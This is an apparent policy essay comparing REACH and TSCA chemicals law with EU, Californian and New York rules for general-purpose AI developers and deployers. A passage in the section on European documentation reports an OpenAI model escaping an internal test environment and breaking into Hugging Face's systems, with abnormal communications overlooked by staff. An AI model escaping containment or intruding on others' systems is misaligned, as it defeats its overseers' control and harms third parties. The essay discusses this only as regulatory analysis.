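# Regulating producers or users: what European and American chemicals law suggests for general-purpose AI

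## Hazard, risk and the two places a rule can apply

Chemicals law places some duties on the companies that make industrial substances and others on the companies that use them. The European Union and the United States divided those duties differently, the EU in its 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH) and the US in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). Both laws have been in force long enough to provide evidence of their effects. Legislators now face a similar choice over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. They can place duties on the developer who trains the model (producer duties), on the businesses that use it (use duties), or on both. Few writers have compared the two fields directly, so most parallels between them are inferences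 from the laws and their results, and hold only as far as a model resembles a chemical.

### A solvent and a language model

Methylene chloride is a volatile solvent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers TSCA, lists adhesives, sealants, degreasers, cleaners and automobile products among its uses. One batch may end up as paint stripper. A manufacturer produces the liquid in bulk, a second company blends it and sells it in tins, and a contractor brushes it onto an old bathtub in a small bathroom. Kevin Hartley died in 2017 after exposure to the solvent while refinishing a bathtub at work, according to *EPA Bans Most Uses of Toxic Methylene Chloride* (2024), a statement from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Another batch from the same plant may be used to make refrigerant or the separators inside electric-car batteries. A 2024 EPA rule allowed both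 uses to continue, according to *EPA Bans Most Uses of Industrial Solvent Methylene Chloride*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone.

A language model passes through a comparable chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles in it. A developer trains the model and releases it. A fine-tuner may train it further on specialised data. An integrator builds it into a finished product. One of Teichmann's examples is a software firm that adds a model to a system for screening job applications. A deployer, in this case the employer, runs that system under its own authority. If the system discriminates, it harms applicants, who bought nothing from anyone in the chain. The same model may also be part of a hospital's diagnostic tool, where the danger is that doctors rely on it too much.

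In each supply chain, the maker sells the same product to customers whose uses vary greatly in how much harm they can do. Some of what makes a use dangerous is present when the product leaves the maker, and the rest arises later.

### Hazard, exposure and the ratio between them

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", although the words are synonyms in everyday speech. A hazard is the harm a substance or model can cause because of its properties, whoever uses it. Haynes Boone reports that EPA found long exposure to methylene chloride can cause neurotoxicity, liver disease, and cancer of the liver or lung, and acute exposure can cause irreversible coma or death. The chemical has the same properties in a sealed drum as in a bathroom. Exposure is the contact between people or the environment and the hazard, and it depends on how somebody uses the product. Risk is the likelihood and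 severity of harm, given both the hazard and the exposure.

Companies that assess substances under REACH express the relation as a number, the risk characterisation ratio. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016), issued by the European Chemicals Agency, defines it for human health as:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ derived no-effect level

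The derived no-effect level is the exposure that the assessor judges safe. For rivers, soil and other parts of the environment, the assessor divides the predicted concentration by the predicted no-effect concentration. A ratio above 1 means the company has not adequately controlled the use. To demonstrate control, it needs ratios below 1, based on robust data, for every use, route into the body, population and duration.

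Suppose a solvent has a safe level of 20 milligrams per cubic metre of air. One customer uses it in a sealed process and another sprays it in the open. The last column repeats the calculation after a new toxicity study has cut the safe level to 2 milligrams. All the numbers are invented.

| Use | Exposure (mg/m³) | Ratio at a safe level of 20 | Ratio at a safe level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed process | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
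| Open spraying, no protection | 240 | 12 | 120 |
| Open spraying with air extraction | 24 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Open spraying with extraction and respirators | 2.4 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Both processes use the same liquid, but at the original safe level the sealed process passes easily, while unprotected spraying produces exposure twelve times that level. Extraction removes nine-tenths of the vapour but still leaves exposure in the spray shop slightly too high, so the assessor would repeat the assessment with respirators added. ECHA allows such repeats provided that companies can introduce the measures in practice. When the new study lowers the safe level, the protected spray shop fails even though nobody there has changed anything. An error in the safe level affects the assessment of every use, whereas an error in an exposure estimate affects only one.

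Ratios from different sources also add up. Someone exposed to the solvent at a ratio of 0.6 at work and 0.6 from a consumer product at home has a combined ratio of 1.2. The employer and the product's seller could each show a passing figure, and neither would see the total, so the guidance includes a step for summing exposures across work and home.

The method has gaps. Some carcinogens and mutagens have no safe level, so assessors either compare exposure with a level of very low concern or argue qualitatively that people will avoid the effect. REACHReady (2019), an industry advice service, warns that the exposure estimate and the no-effect level both rest on assumptions, models and worst-case scenarios. The assessment also covers only normal operation, not accidents, and a separate EU directive deals with major ones. This matters for the comparison with AI because much of what people fear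 from capable models is deliberate misuse. Teichmann notes that the AI Act obliges providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Language models have no accepted no-effect level yet, so for AI the ratio can help sort information but cannot be calculated.

### REACH, TSCA and the AI Act

The first article of REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which entered into force in 2007, makes manufacturers, importers and downstream users responsible for avoiding harm. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and include safety data. According to the European Commission's overview, *REACH Regulation*, ECHA manages the central database and coordinates the evaluation of what companies submit, and the law is being revised. Member states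 enforce it. A downstream user is a company that uses a substance in its industrial or professional activity without making or importing it. ECHA's *About the REACH Regulation*, a set of tips for such companies, includes professional cleaners and painters but excludes private consumers. Suppliers describe the conditions of safe use in a document called an exposure scenario, and downstream users must apply those conditions or take alternative action.

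Under TSCA, EPA evaluates a chemical's risks itself, whereas a European manufacturer writes the first assessment of its own substance. Congress passed TSCA in 1976 to have EPA evaluate industrial and commercial chemicals for "unreasonable risks" at every stage from manufacture to disposal. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for the Congressional Research Service, explain that Congress amended it in 2016 partly because of long-standing concern that EPA had too little authority to obtain information and to regulate. The current section 6, published in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives EPA three years, and at most six months more, to decide whether a high-priority chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its conditions of use, which are the circumstances in which people make, use and dispose of it. EPA must leave costs out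 of that decision. If it finds such a risk, it must regulate until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The parties it can bind include manufacturers, processors, distributors and commercial users.

The EU adopted its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in 2024. Teichmann writes that earlier drafts dealt only with end uses and that the final text added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, a "provider" develops and supplies a model or a system, and a "deployer" uses a system professionally under its own authority. Model providers must document how they built and tested the model and pass information to the companies that integrate it. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the model providers, and national market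 surveillance authorities supervise AI systems in general.

### What triggers a rule, and whom it binds

Arguments about regulation often conflate two distinctions. The first is what triggers a rule. A hazard-based rule applies because of a substance's properties, while a risk-based rule applies because those properties and exposure together make harm likely or serious enough. The second is whether the rule binds the producer or the user. Actual chemicals rules include all four combinations, although people may associate hazard with production, where a substance gets its properties, and risk with use, where workers are exposed to it.

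| | Rule at production | Rule at use |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based | EU classification and labelling: suppliers sort substances into hazard classes and label them accordingly | REACH authorisation: after a set date, only authorised companies may use a listed substance of very high concern |
| Risk-based | TSCA section 6: a ban or cap on manufacture after EPA finds unreasonable risk; also REACH registration, where the safety assessment includes exposure | EPA's methylene chloride rule: employers in the permitted uses must keep the vapour below a workplace limit |

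Of these entries, labelling is the clearest example of regulating by hazard, because a flammability label depends only on the liquid itself. Workplace limits matter only when someone may be exposed to the substance, so they are the clearest example of regulating by risk. Authorisation combines the two, since a substance is listed because of its hazard, but ECHA explains that an applicant obtains permission by showing either that the risk is adequately controlled or that the socio-economic benefits outweigh it.

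REACH registration can require producers to assess risk as well as hazard. It resembles a hazard rule because producers carry it out and much of the data concerns intrinsic properties. However, *General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports* (2007), the annex that governs the safety assessment, requires a comparison of adverse effects with "known or reasonably foreseeable exposure". According to ECHA, a company that registers ten tonnes or more a year must carry out a chemical safety assessment. If the substance meets the criteria for certain hazard classes, the company must also estimate exposure and characterise risk, which means estimating conditions in other people's workplaces.

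TSCA works in the opposite direction, since evidence about a chemical's use can lead to limits on its manufacture. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, section 6 lets it prohibit or cap all manufacture of the chemical, or prohibit manufacture for a particular use. EPA can also require warnings, regulate commercial use and disposal, or make manufacturers replace or buy back what they have sold.

EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) ended consumer access to methylene chloride, a solvent, and restricted its industrial and commercial use. About half of the uses covered by TSCA, which excludes drugs, pesticides, foods and beauty products, would end, an EPA official told reporters, according to E&E News' *EPA sets partial ban on widely used but deadly chemical*. For the remaining uses, EPA set a workplace limit of 2 parts per million, compared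 with the 25 allowed by the federal workplace safety agency, the trade publisher BNP Media reported. A use-level rule like this has to fit a great many workplaces, and EPA (2025) extended the deadlines for non-federal laboratories in November 2025. The rule was before a federal appeals court in September 2026.

The wording of section 6 suggests one reason why EPA regulated consumer products at the source. EPA's power over methods of use extends to "commercial use", and a householder with a tin of paint stripper is not a commercial user, so EPA has to protect that person by regulating someone further up the supply chain. The statute does not say this explicitly, but the inference is hard to avoid. A regulator of AI would face the same difficulty with members of the public who use a model directly.

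The AI Act also fits more than one cell. Developers have additional duties for a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, even before anyone has deployed it. In chemicals terms, this is a hazard trigger at production, with training compute used as a proxy for dangerous properties. But the developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, which requires some idea of how the model will be used. The Act's high-risk category, by contrast, depends on the specific use, as Teichmann points out, so it covers a general-purpose model in a recruitment system but not necessarily the same model when it drafts advertisements.

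### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The usual way to decide which of the two places a rule should apply comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls it the principle of the "least-cost avoider", under which responsibility should rest with the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

The principle tends to split a duty in two because different parties are best placed to supply the ratio's two numbers. The bottom number naturally comes from the producer, since one set of toxicity tests serves every customer and repeating them would waste money and laboratory animals. Users are better placed to supply the top number because it depends on conditions at their own sites, such as the air in a spray shop, which only the shop can measure. REACH roughly follows this logic. Its preamble, reproduced in reachonline.eu's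 *downstream users*, describes a "chain of responsibilities" in which suppliers communicate what they know about a substance and downstream users manage the risks of their own uses. If the supplier's safety data sheet does not cover a use, the user generally has to assess that use itself.

The cost of preventing harm, however, depends on more than knowledge. A battery-separator plant can install monitors and train a stable workforce, so workplace controls make sense there. Bathtub refinishing happens in thousands of bathrooms that no inspector will visit, and a contractor may have neither the equipment nor the time to ventilate each one. The contractor is therefore a poor choice to carry the whole duty, despite knowing the exposure best. Stopping the sale of the stripper costs less than policing the bathrooms. On this reading, the 2024 rule applied the same principle to both uses of the chemical,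 which led to workplace controls for the plants and a sales ban for the stripper.

People often disagree about who could have prevented a harm from AI at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added guardrails, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They concede that reasonable people will disagree about which step was cheapest, but still offer some rough distinctions. Developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures such as invented facts, while users may be best placed to prevent their own intentional misuse. For output that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, they suggest that everyone in the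 production chain could be jointly liable.

Teichmann reaches a similar division using four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. If a language model reproduces personal data from its training set, the developer can adjust the training or add a filter, while the deployer can do much less. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the developer cannot do for every customer. Control, foreseeability and capability all more or less concern who can prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Benefit instead rests on the idea that those who profit should pay, so it could justify a duty on a developer even where a deployer could prevent the harm more cheaply.

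The principle does not remove the trade-off between upstream and downstream rules. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a rule is blunter the further upstream it applies, because it affects good and bad uses alike. The same capacity can produce both phishing emails and legitimate marketing copy. Rules further downstream can target a particular use, but somebody must then monitor that use, and the job may fall to businesses without the money or incentive to do it. Splitting the duty also makes each party depend on information from the other. The spray shop needs to know the manufacturer's safe level, and the manufacturer needs to know that somebody is spraying. If either is not told, both can do their own half properly and the ratio will still be wrong.

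### The map of roles

The terms line up as follows. The correspondence is an inference from how the roles work, and none of the three laws states it.

| Chemicals | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Hazard: the harm the substance can cause | Capability: what the model can do that could cause harm |
| Exposure: who comes into contact with it, how and how much | Deployment: who uses the model, for which tasks and with what checks |
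| Manufacturer or importer | Developer, the AI Act's provider of a model |
| Formulator, a downstream user who blends substances into mixtures | Integrator, the AI Act's provider of a system |
| Industrial or professional downstream user | Deployer |
| Consumer | Private user |
| Neighbours whom a substance reaches through air or water | People affected by a system they do not use, such as job applicants |

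Comparisons need the most care in the middle of the chain, where the two laws draw different lines. REACH classes both the company that blends the paint stripper and the contractor who applies it as downstream users, though the blender has extra duties as a supplier. Under the AI Act, the firm that builds the recruitment system is a provider, like the developer of the model inside it, and only the employer is a deployer. A finding about "downstream users" under REACH may therefore concern integrators, deployers or both. The table has no row for fine-tuners because fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities, whereas ordinary use of a solvent does not change its toxicity.

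## Who must produce the safety data

The safe level in the risk characterisation ratio comes from toxicity tests, which someone must commission before an assessor can calculate the ratio. REACH makes the company that wants to sell the substance responsible for these tests. The original 1976 TSCA made no one responsible, so a company could sell an untested chemical until EPA had enough evidence to demand tests. Developers of general-purpose AI models test their own products and write up the results, under laws that resemble REACH in some respects and the original TSCA in others.

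### Registration under REACH

Article 5 of the REACH regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is headed "No data, no market". It bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, unless an exemption applies. The rule applies even if nobody suspects the substance of causing harm, so a lack of data hurts the seller rather than the regulator. Chemicals already on sale came under the rule in stages between 2010 and 2018, according to *About REACH registration*, an ECHA leaflet for companies that use chemicals.

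The core of a registration is a technical dossier in which the company identifies itself and the substance, describes how it makes the substance and what the substance is used for, states the hazard classification and summarises the studies. The list of required studies grows with the tonnage. Before running the most demanding studies, which are required at high volumes and often involve long animal experiments, the company submits a testing proposal and waits for ECHA to decide whether the experiment should go ahead.

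Several companies often make the same substance, and REACH requires them to file jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the classification, study summaries and testing proposals for the whole group, and the others add their own details and uses. A company can file its own data if the joint route would cost too much, expose trade secrets or commit it to studies it disagrees with, but it has to explain why. A later registrant may rely on existing studies if it shows that its substance is the same, including its impurities, and the earlier registrants give permission. Because companies share data, one bad study can support the registrations of every company that sells the substance.

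Companies can supply some of the data without new experiments. Under REACH, they must avoid testing on vertebrates wherever possible and instead use cell cultures, computer predictions or "read-across" (borrowing results from a chemically similar substance). They must justify each substitution. Any toxicity tests they run must use recognised methods and follow good laboratory practice, an international quality standard for planning, running and recording studies.

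At ten tonnes or more a year, the company also writes up its safety assessment in a chemical safety report. The report covers dangers to health and the environment, physical dangers such as explosion, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. For more hazardous substances, the sections on exposure and risk must address every use the company has identified. The company must then apply the necessary control measures and, where suitable, recommend them to customers. It may ask an experienced assessor to review parts of the registration, but the company chooses the assessor.

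Once the file arrives, ECHA normally has three weeks to check that every required element is there. Article 20 excludes "the quality or the adequacy" of the data from this completeness check. ECHA sets a deadline for supplying anything missing and rejects the registration if the company misses it. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production. The slogan of Article 5 is therefore accurate in that a seller needs data, but ECHA does not have to judge the quality of the data before sales begin.

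That judgement comes in the compliance check, which may happen years later or not at all. Under Article 41 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, ECHA may examine any registration to check whether the studies meet the requirements, whether the company's reasons for skipping a test are valid, and whether its risk measures are adequate. Within twelve months of starting the check, ECHA may draft a decision demanding the missing information, and the company can keep selling in the meantime. ECHA originally had to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising this to 20%, and the EU adopted that figure in 2020, with deadlines of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes a year and 2027 for the rest.

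### Testing under TSCA

Under the 1976 Act, EPA had to issue a rule to get test data on a chemical already on sale. To justify the rule, it had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had substantial contact with it. In either case, it also had to show that existing data were insufficient to predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary. The first option was circular, because the best evidence that a chemical may be harmful is usually a toxicity test. The second avoided this problem but required exposure data, which EPA generally had to obtain at its own expense.

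The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that fourteen years after the Act passed, EPA had complete test data for six chemicals and had not finished assessing them. By the time of GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA had used its power to require testing for fewer than 200, or about 0.3%, of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. Another GAO report titled *Chemical Regulation*, from 2013, counted 34 chemicals for which EPA had required tests since 2009. A testing rule could take three to five years to finalise and the tests another two to two and a half, so EPA might wait more than seven years for data after deciding to require it.

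Some of the other chemicals had still been studied. Under a voluntary programme that began in 1998, companies agreed to supply basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced or imported in amounts of a million pounds or more a year. Industry declined to test another 300 that EPA had originally identified. Companies also had a reason not to volunteer, since paying for a study helped competitors who had paid nothing. Some American manufacturers said they would supply data only if foreign exporters shared the cost. The joint dossier in REACH deals with this problem by making every seller a registrant.

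New chemicals went through a separate procedure. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production and include whatever test data it already had. Most had none, because the Act did not require any, and GAO found that companies generally did not test voluntarily. The rule gave them little reason to, since they would have had to hand over any worrying results.

EPA filled the gap with models that predicted a chemical's toxicity from chemicals with similar molecular structures. Based on limited validation studies, it believed that the models raised false alarms more often than they missed real dangers. GAO was less satisfied with them, especially for general health effects, where a prediction depends on finding a suitable similar chemical. The company's estimates of volume and use could also change after the review, and the company did not have to update them unless EPA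 had issued a special rule for that chemical. About 95% of the notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential, and EPA generally could not share that information even with state environmental agencies. GAO noted in 2009 that European law, by contrast, generally places the burden of providing health data on companies.

In 2016 Congress let EPA require tests by order instead of by rule, and without first finding a risk when it needs the data to evaluate a chemical or review a notice. HSToday, a security news site, notes that EPA must also make a determination on every new chemical. Under the old Act, a company could begin production if EPA let the review period run out, but now it has to wait for the determination. Congress did not adopt a minimum data set like Europe's, so EPA still has to ask for whatever data the notice lacks.

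EPA has lately required very little testing. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review published in June, reports that EPA had issued no order under its main testing power since October 2024. The firm expected none until EPA had reviewed existing studies that companies must now submit by May 2027. For new chemicals, 571 submissions were waiting, and EPA had made only 13 findings in 2026 that a substance or use was "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. Every other completed review found that it might, which obliges EPA to issue an order. Such a finding is weak evidence that a chemical is harmful, because EPA has difficulty ruling out harm when data are thin. But it shifts some of the burden of missing data to the company, as in Europe.

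### What the European dossiers contained

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) tested the quality of producer-written data for the federal environment agency. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, selected 1,932 dossiers on substances that companies make or import in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, and could evaluate 1,814 of them. They used standard decision trees to compare eight items in each dossier, including genetic toxicity, effects on reproduction and accumulation in living things, with what REACH requires.

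The screening found 58% of the dossiers non-compliant and left 42% unresolved. Only one dossier passed on everything. In the non-compliant dossiers, companies had often tested a material that did not match the substance they were registering, or had run studies that departed from the official guidelines. Most of the unresolved cases involved borrowed data, often read-across, or a justification for omitting a test, and the screening could not determine whether those arguments were sound.

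*Availability of Health and Environmental Data for High Tonnage Chemicals under REACH* (Springer 2015) explains that a single failed item made the whole dossier non-compliant. Such strict scoring over many items produces low pass rates even when most of the work is sound. If each of eight items independently had a 90% chance of passing, only 43% of dossiers would pass on all eight. Most of the failed dossiers fell short on one or two items. Umweltbundesamt, the environment agency, put the share that failed on two or more at 27%.

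A closer review, with results in 2018, instead gave its headline figures for individual items. On average, about a third of the items complied, a third lacked important data and a third remained unresolved, according to BfR. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reported almost the same numbers as shares of chemicals, which wrongly suggests that a third of the substances had fully compliant dossiers. The agencies also examined 2,053 dossiers for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) reports that, on average, 45% of items in these dossiers complied, 24% did not and 31% remained unresolved. The non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46% depending on the item.

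In its reply to the first results, the German chemical industry association VCI called the accusations largely unjustified (VCI 2015). VCI's members wrote many of the dossiers, so its view deserves less weight, but BfR partly agreed. It warned against concluding that all the dossiers in question were incomplete, because the law requires companies to avoid animal tests and to justify omitting them.

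ECHA's own checks found failure rates at least as high, but it chose the samples to find problems, so the rates don't represent REACH dossiers in general. By the end of 2013 it had checked more than 1,000 dossiers from the first registration deadline, most of them selected non-randomly, and found 69% non-compliant, according to an ECHA director's abstract in BfR's *Mind the Gap*. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks (74%), many of which concerned substances of potential concern, the Food Packaging Forum reported.

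CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five-year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a consultancy's summary of the agency's June 2026 report, gives the latest figures, which cover 2021 to 2025. ECHA evaluated over 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions, in which it demanded 6,693 further pieces of information, or between five and six per decision. The true failure rate is probably higher than the 12% found by dividing decisions by dossiers, because one decision can cover several companies that registered the same substance. The checks had reached 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes, and the summary still lists substantial non-compliance in many dossiers.

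Registration files also go out of date. REACH requires registrants to update them without undue delay when they learn of new risks or uses. But the Food Packaging Forum reported that, in a 2019 enforcement exercise, 55% of companies had no system for doing so and 18% were in breach. Companies that had joined a shared dossier had little incentive to keep contributing to it. ECHA's announcement of the June 2026 report, reposted by Certifico (2026), again listed data quality and late updates among the problems.

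Even so, REACH produced far more usable information than the old TSCA did. The German reviewers could count gaps because thousands of companies had filed at least some information and the law specified what they had to file. EPA had no comparable set of filings to check.

### What AI developers must document in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to keep up-to-date documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against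 attack. The provider runs the tests or pays someone else to. Unlike the REACH annexes, neither article lists the tests required.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory adopts a framework for judging systemic risks. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a "model report" that includes its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This goes further than REACH, where outside review is optional. The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

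The Commission has less power over AI models before release than ECHA has over chemicals before sale, but more afterwards. A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and there is no equivalent of REACH's three-week wait. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. ECHA has no comparable power over a registrant whose data turn out to be poor.

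The AI Office began asking for information almost at once, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

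In one of those incidents, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear whether the documentation and testing duties cover a model that the developer has not decided to release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

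Article 9 of REACH also exempts research, on conditions. A company that wants to make an unregistered substance for product development must notify ECHA of the substance, the expected quantity and the customers who will handle it. ECHA can limit handling to those customers' staff under reasonably controlled conditions, keep the substance from the public and require the company to collect what is left over. The exemption lasts five years unless ECHA extends it. A similar rule for AI would require developers to declare their most capable unreleased models and describe how they contain them. The parallel is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a chemical, could act to escape containment, but that strengthens the case for notification.

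### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model.

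Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states as having identical requirements for the report, in which the developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing this. California also asks large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, which addresses some risks that the EU's market-based trigger may miss.

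New York adds a step that looks more like registration. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company but, unlike a REACH dossier, includes no safety studies. A new office in the department also receives developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original bill would have let the state attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol while the public saw a redacted one. Under the final Act, the attorney general keeps a role in enforcement alongside the department, Davis Polk notes.

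| Rule | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | Does sale depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Manufacturer or importer | ECHA, with much of the file public online | Yes, but ECHA first checks only that the file is complete |
| TSCA, 1976 | Nobody, unless EPA issued a rule | EPA | No |
| TSCA since 2016 | Manufacturer, if EPA requires it | EPA | A new chemical needs an EPA finding, though not a fixed set of tests |
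| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developer | AI Office, on request | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or recall the model later |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Signatories must report before release but need no approval |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer | The public, in summary | Developers must publish a report at deployment but need no approval |

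### Whether model reports will have the same gaps

AI developers have the same incentive as chemical registrants. In both cases, the company that writes the safety report profits from selling the product, chooses much of the evidence and can usually start selling before an official has judged the report's quality. For that reason alone, we should expect some model reports to have flaws like those in the dossiers that the German reviewers failed.

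The two most common faults in those dossiers also have close counterparts in AI. The first is testing a material that does not match the registered substance. An AI developer does the equivalent if it tests one version of a model and releases another, or tests the model without the search tools and software that customers will connect to it. The second fault, departing from the test guidelines, is harder to commit in AI because there are few agreed guidelines, but that shortage leaves the regulator worse off. A toxicologist who follows an official method has to choose doses and record effects in a prescribed way, whereas a model's score on a dangerous task depends heavily on how much time, skill and computing power the testers use to get its best performance. A test done with little effort can make a capable model look harmless, and someone reading a short summary may be unable to tell.

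OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, illustrates a problem with having companies report on their own testing. According to a commentary in Huxiu, the company admitted that the model had misbehaved in several ways under reduced safeguards. Outside safety experts found that staff had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and had let training continue. The commentary accuses OpenAI of avoiding the question of its safety culture. This is a single incident report, read by a critic, and it cannot show how often the reports that developers write before release fail. It does suggest that a company can be candid about how its model behaved in tests and much less candid about the people who ran them.

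There are reasons to expect AI reports to do better in some respects. ECHA received almost 19,000 initial registrations between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group, while the AI Office's first requests went to a few dozen companies. Officials could read every model report in full and question the developer about it, which ECHA could never do with its dossiers. Outsiders can also repeat many tests on a released model cheaply, without a laboratory or animals, so false claims about its everyday behaviour should come to light fairly soon. But developers have good reasons to keep private the details of tests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, and the public summaries required in California and New York are weakest on these risks, where the harm could be greatest.

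*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH as a precedent for national registries of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before deployment, giving its size, training compute, data sources, security and evaluation results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses would have to check that any such model they use is registered, which would give them a reason to avoid unregistered ones, much as REACH leads chemical users to check their suppliers' registrations. The twice-yearly updates would help with outdated files, a problem ECHA has with REACH registrations.

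The proposal's approach to testing is closer to the old TSCA than to REACH. McKernon and colleagues want a registry that mostly collects information developers already have, with no licensing and no mandatory standards. American chemical companies filed notices under the old TSCA on much the same terms, and those that had run no tests submitted no test data. A government could use such a registry to learn which models exist and who made them. To learn what the models can do, it would also need to require a fixed set of evaluations or give an official the power to order them. Capabilities change within months, so a fixed set would date quickly, and the power to order tests seems the better fit. EPA has had that power since 2016, but its long pause in using it since October 2024 shows that regulators also need the staff and the will to order tests.

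## Which products the duties cover

A law that requires safety tests must define which products need them. Under REACH, this depends on the weight of a substance that a company makes or imports. Under the main AI laws, it depends mostly on the amount of computation used in training. A company can measure both before it sells anything, whereas exposure to a chemical and the capability of a model are much harder to measure. Legislators in both fields also had to decide how to treat products already on the market.

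### Tonnage bands

A company's duties under REACH depend on how many tonnes of a substance it makes in the EU or imports into it each year. Duties begin at 1 tonne and increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. *Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, a guide from the French national research centre (CNRS), explains that each band adds tests to those required in the bands below it.

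| Tonnes a year per company | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties such as flammability and solubility; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; acute toxicity; short-term harm to water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
| 10 to 100 | Mutations in mammalian cells; a 28-day repeated-dose study; screening for effects on reproduction; short-term harm to fish |
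| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day repeated-dose study; effects on the unborn young of one species; long-term harm to water fleas and fish; accumulation in fish |
| 1,000 or more | A longer reproduction study covering the next generation; effects on the unborn young of a second species; long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms; in some cases a cancer study |

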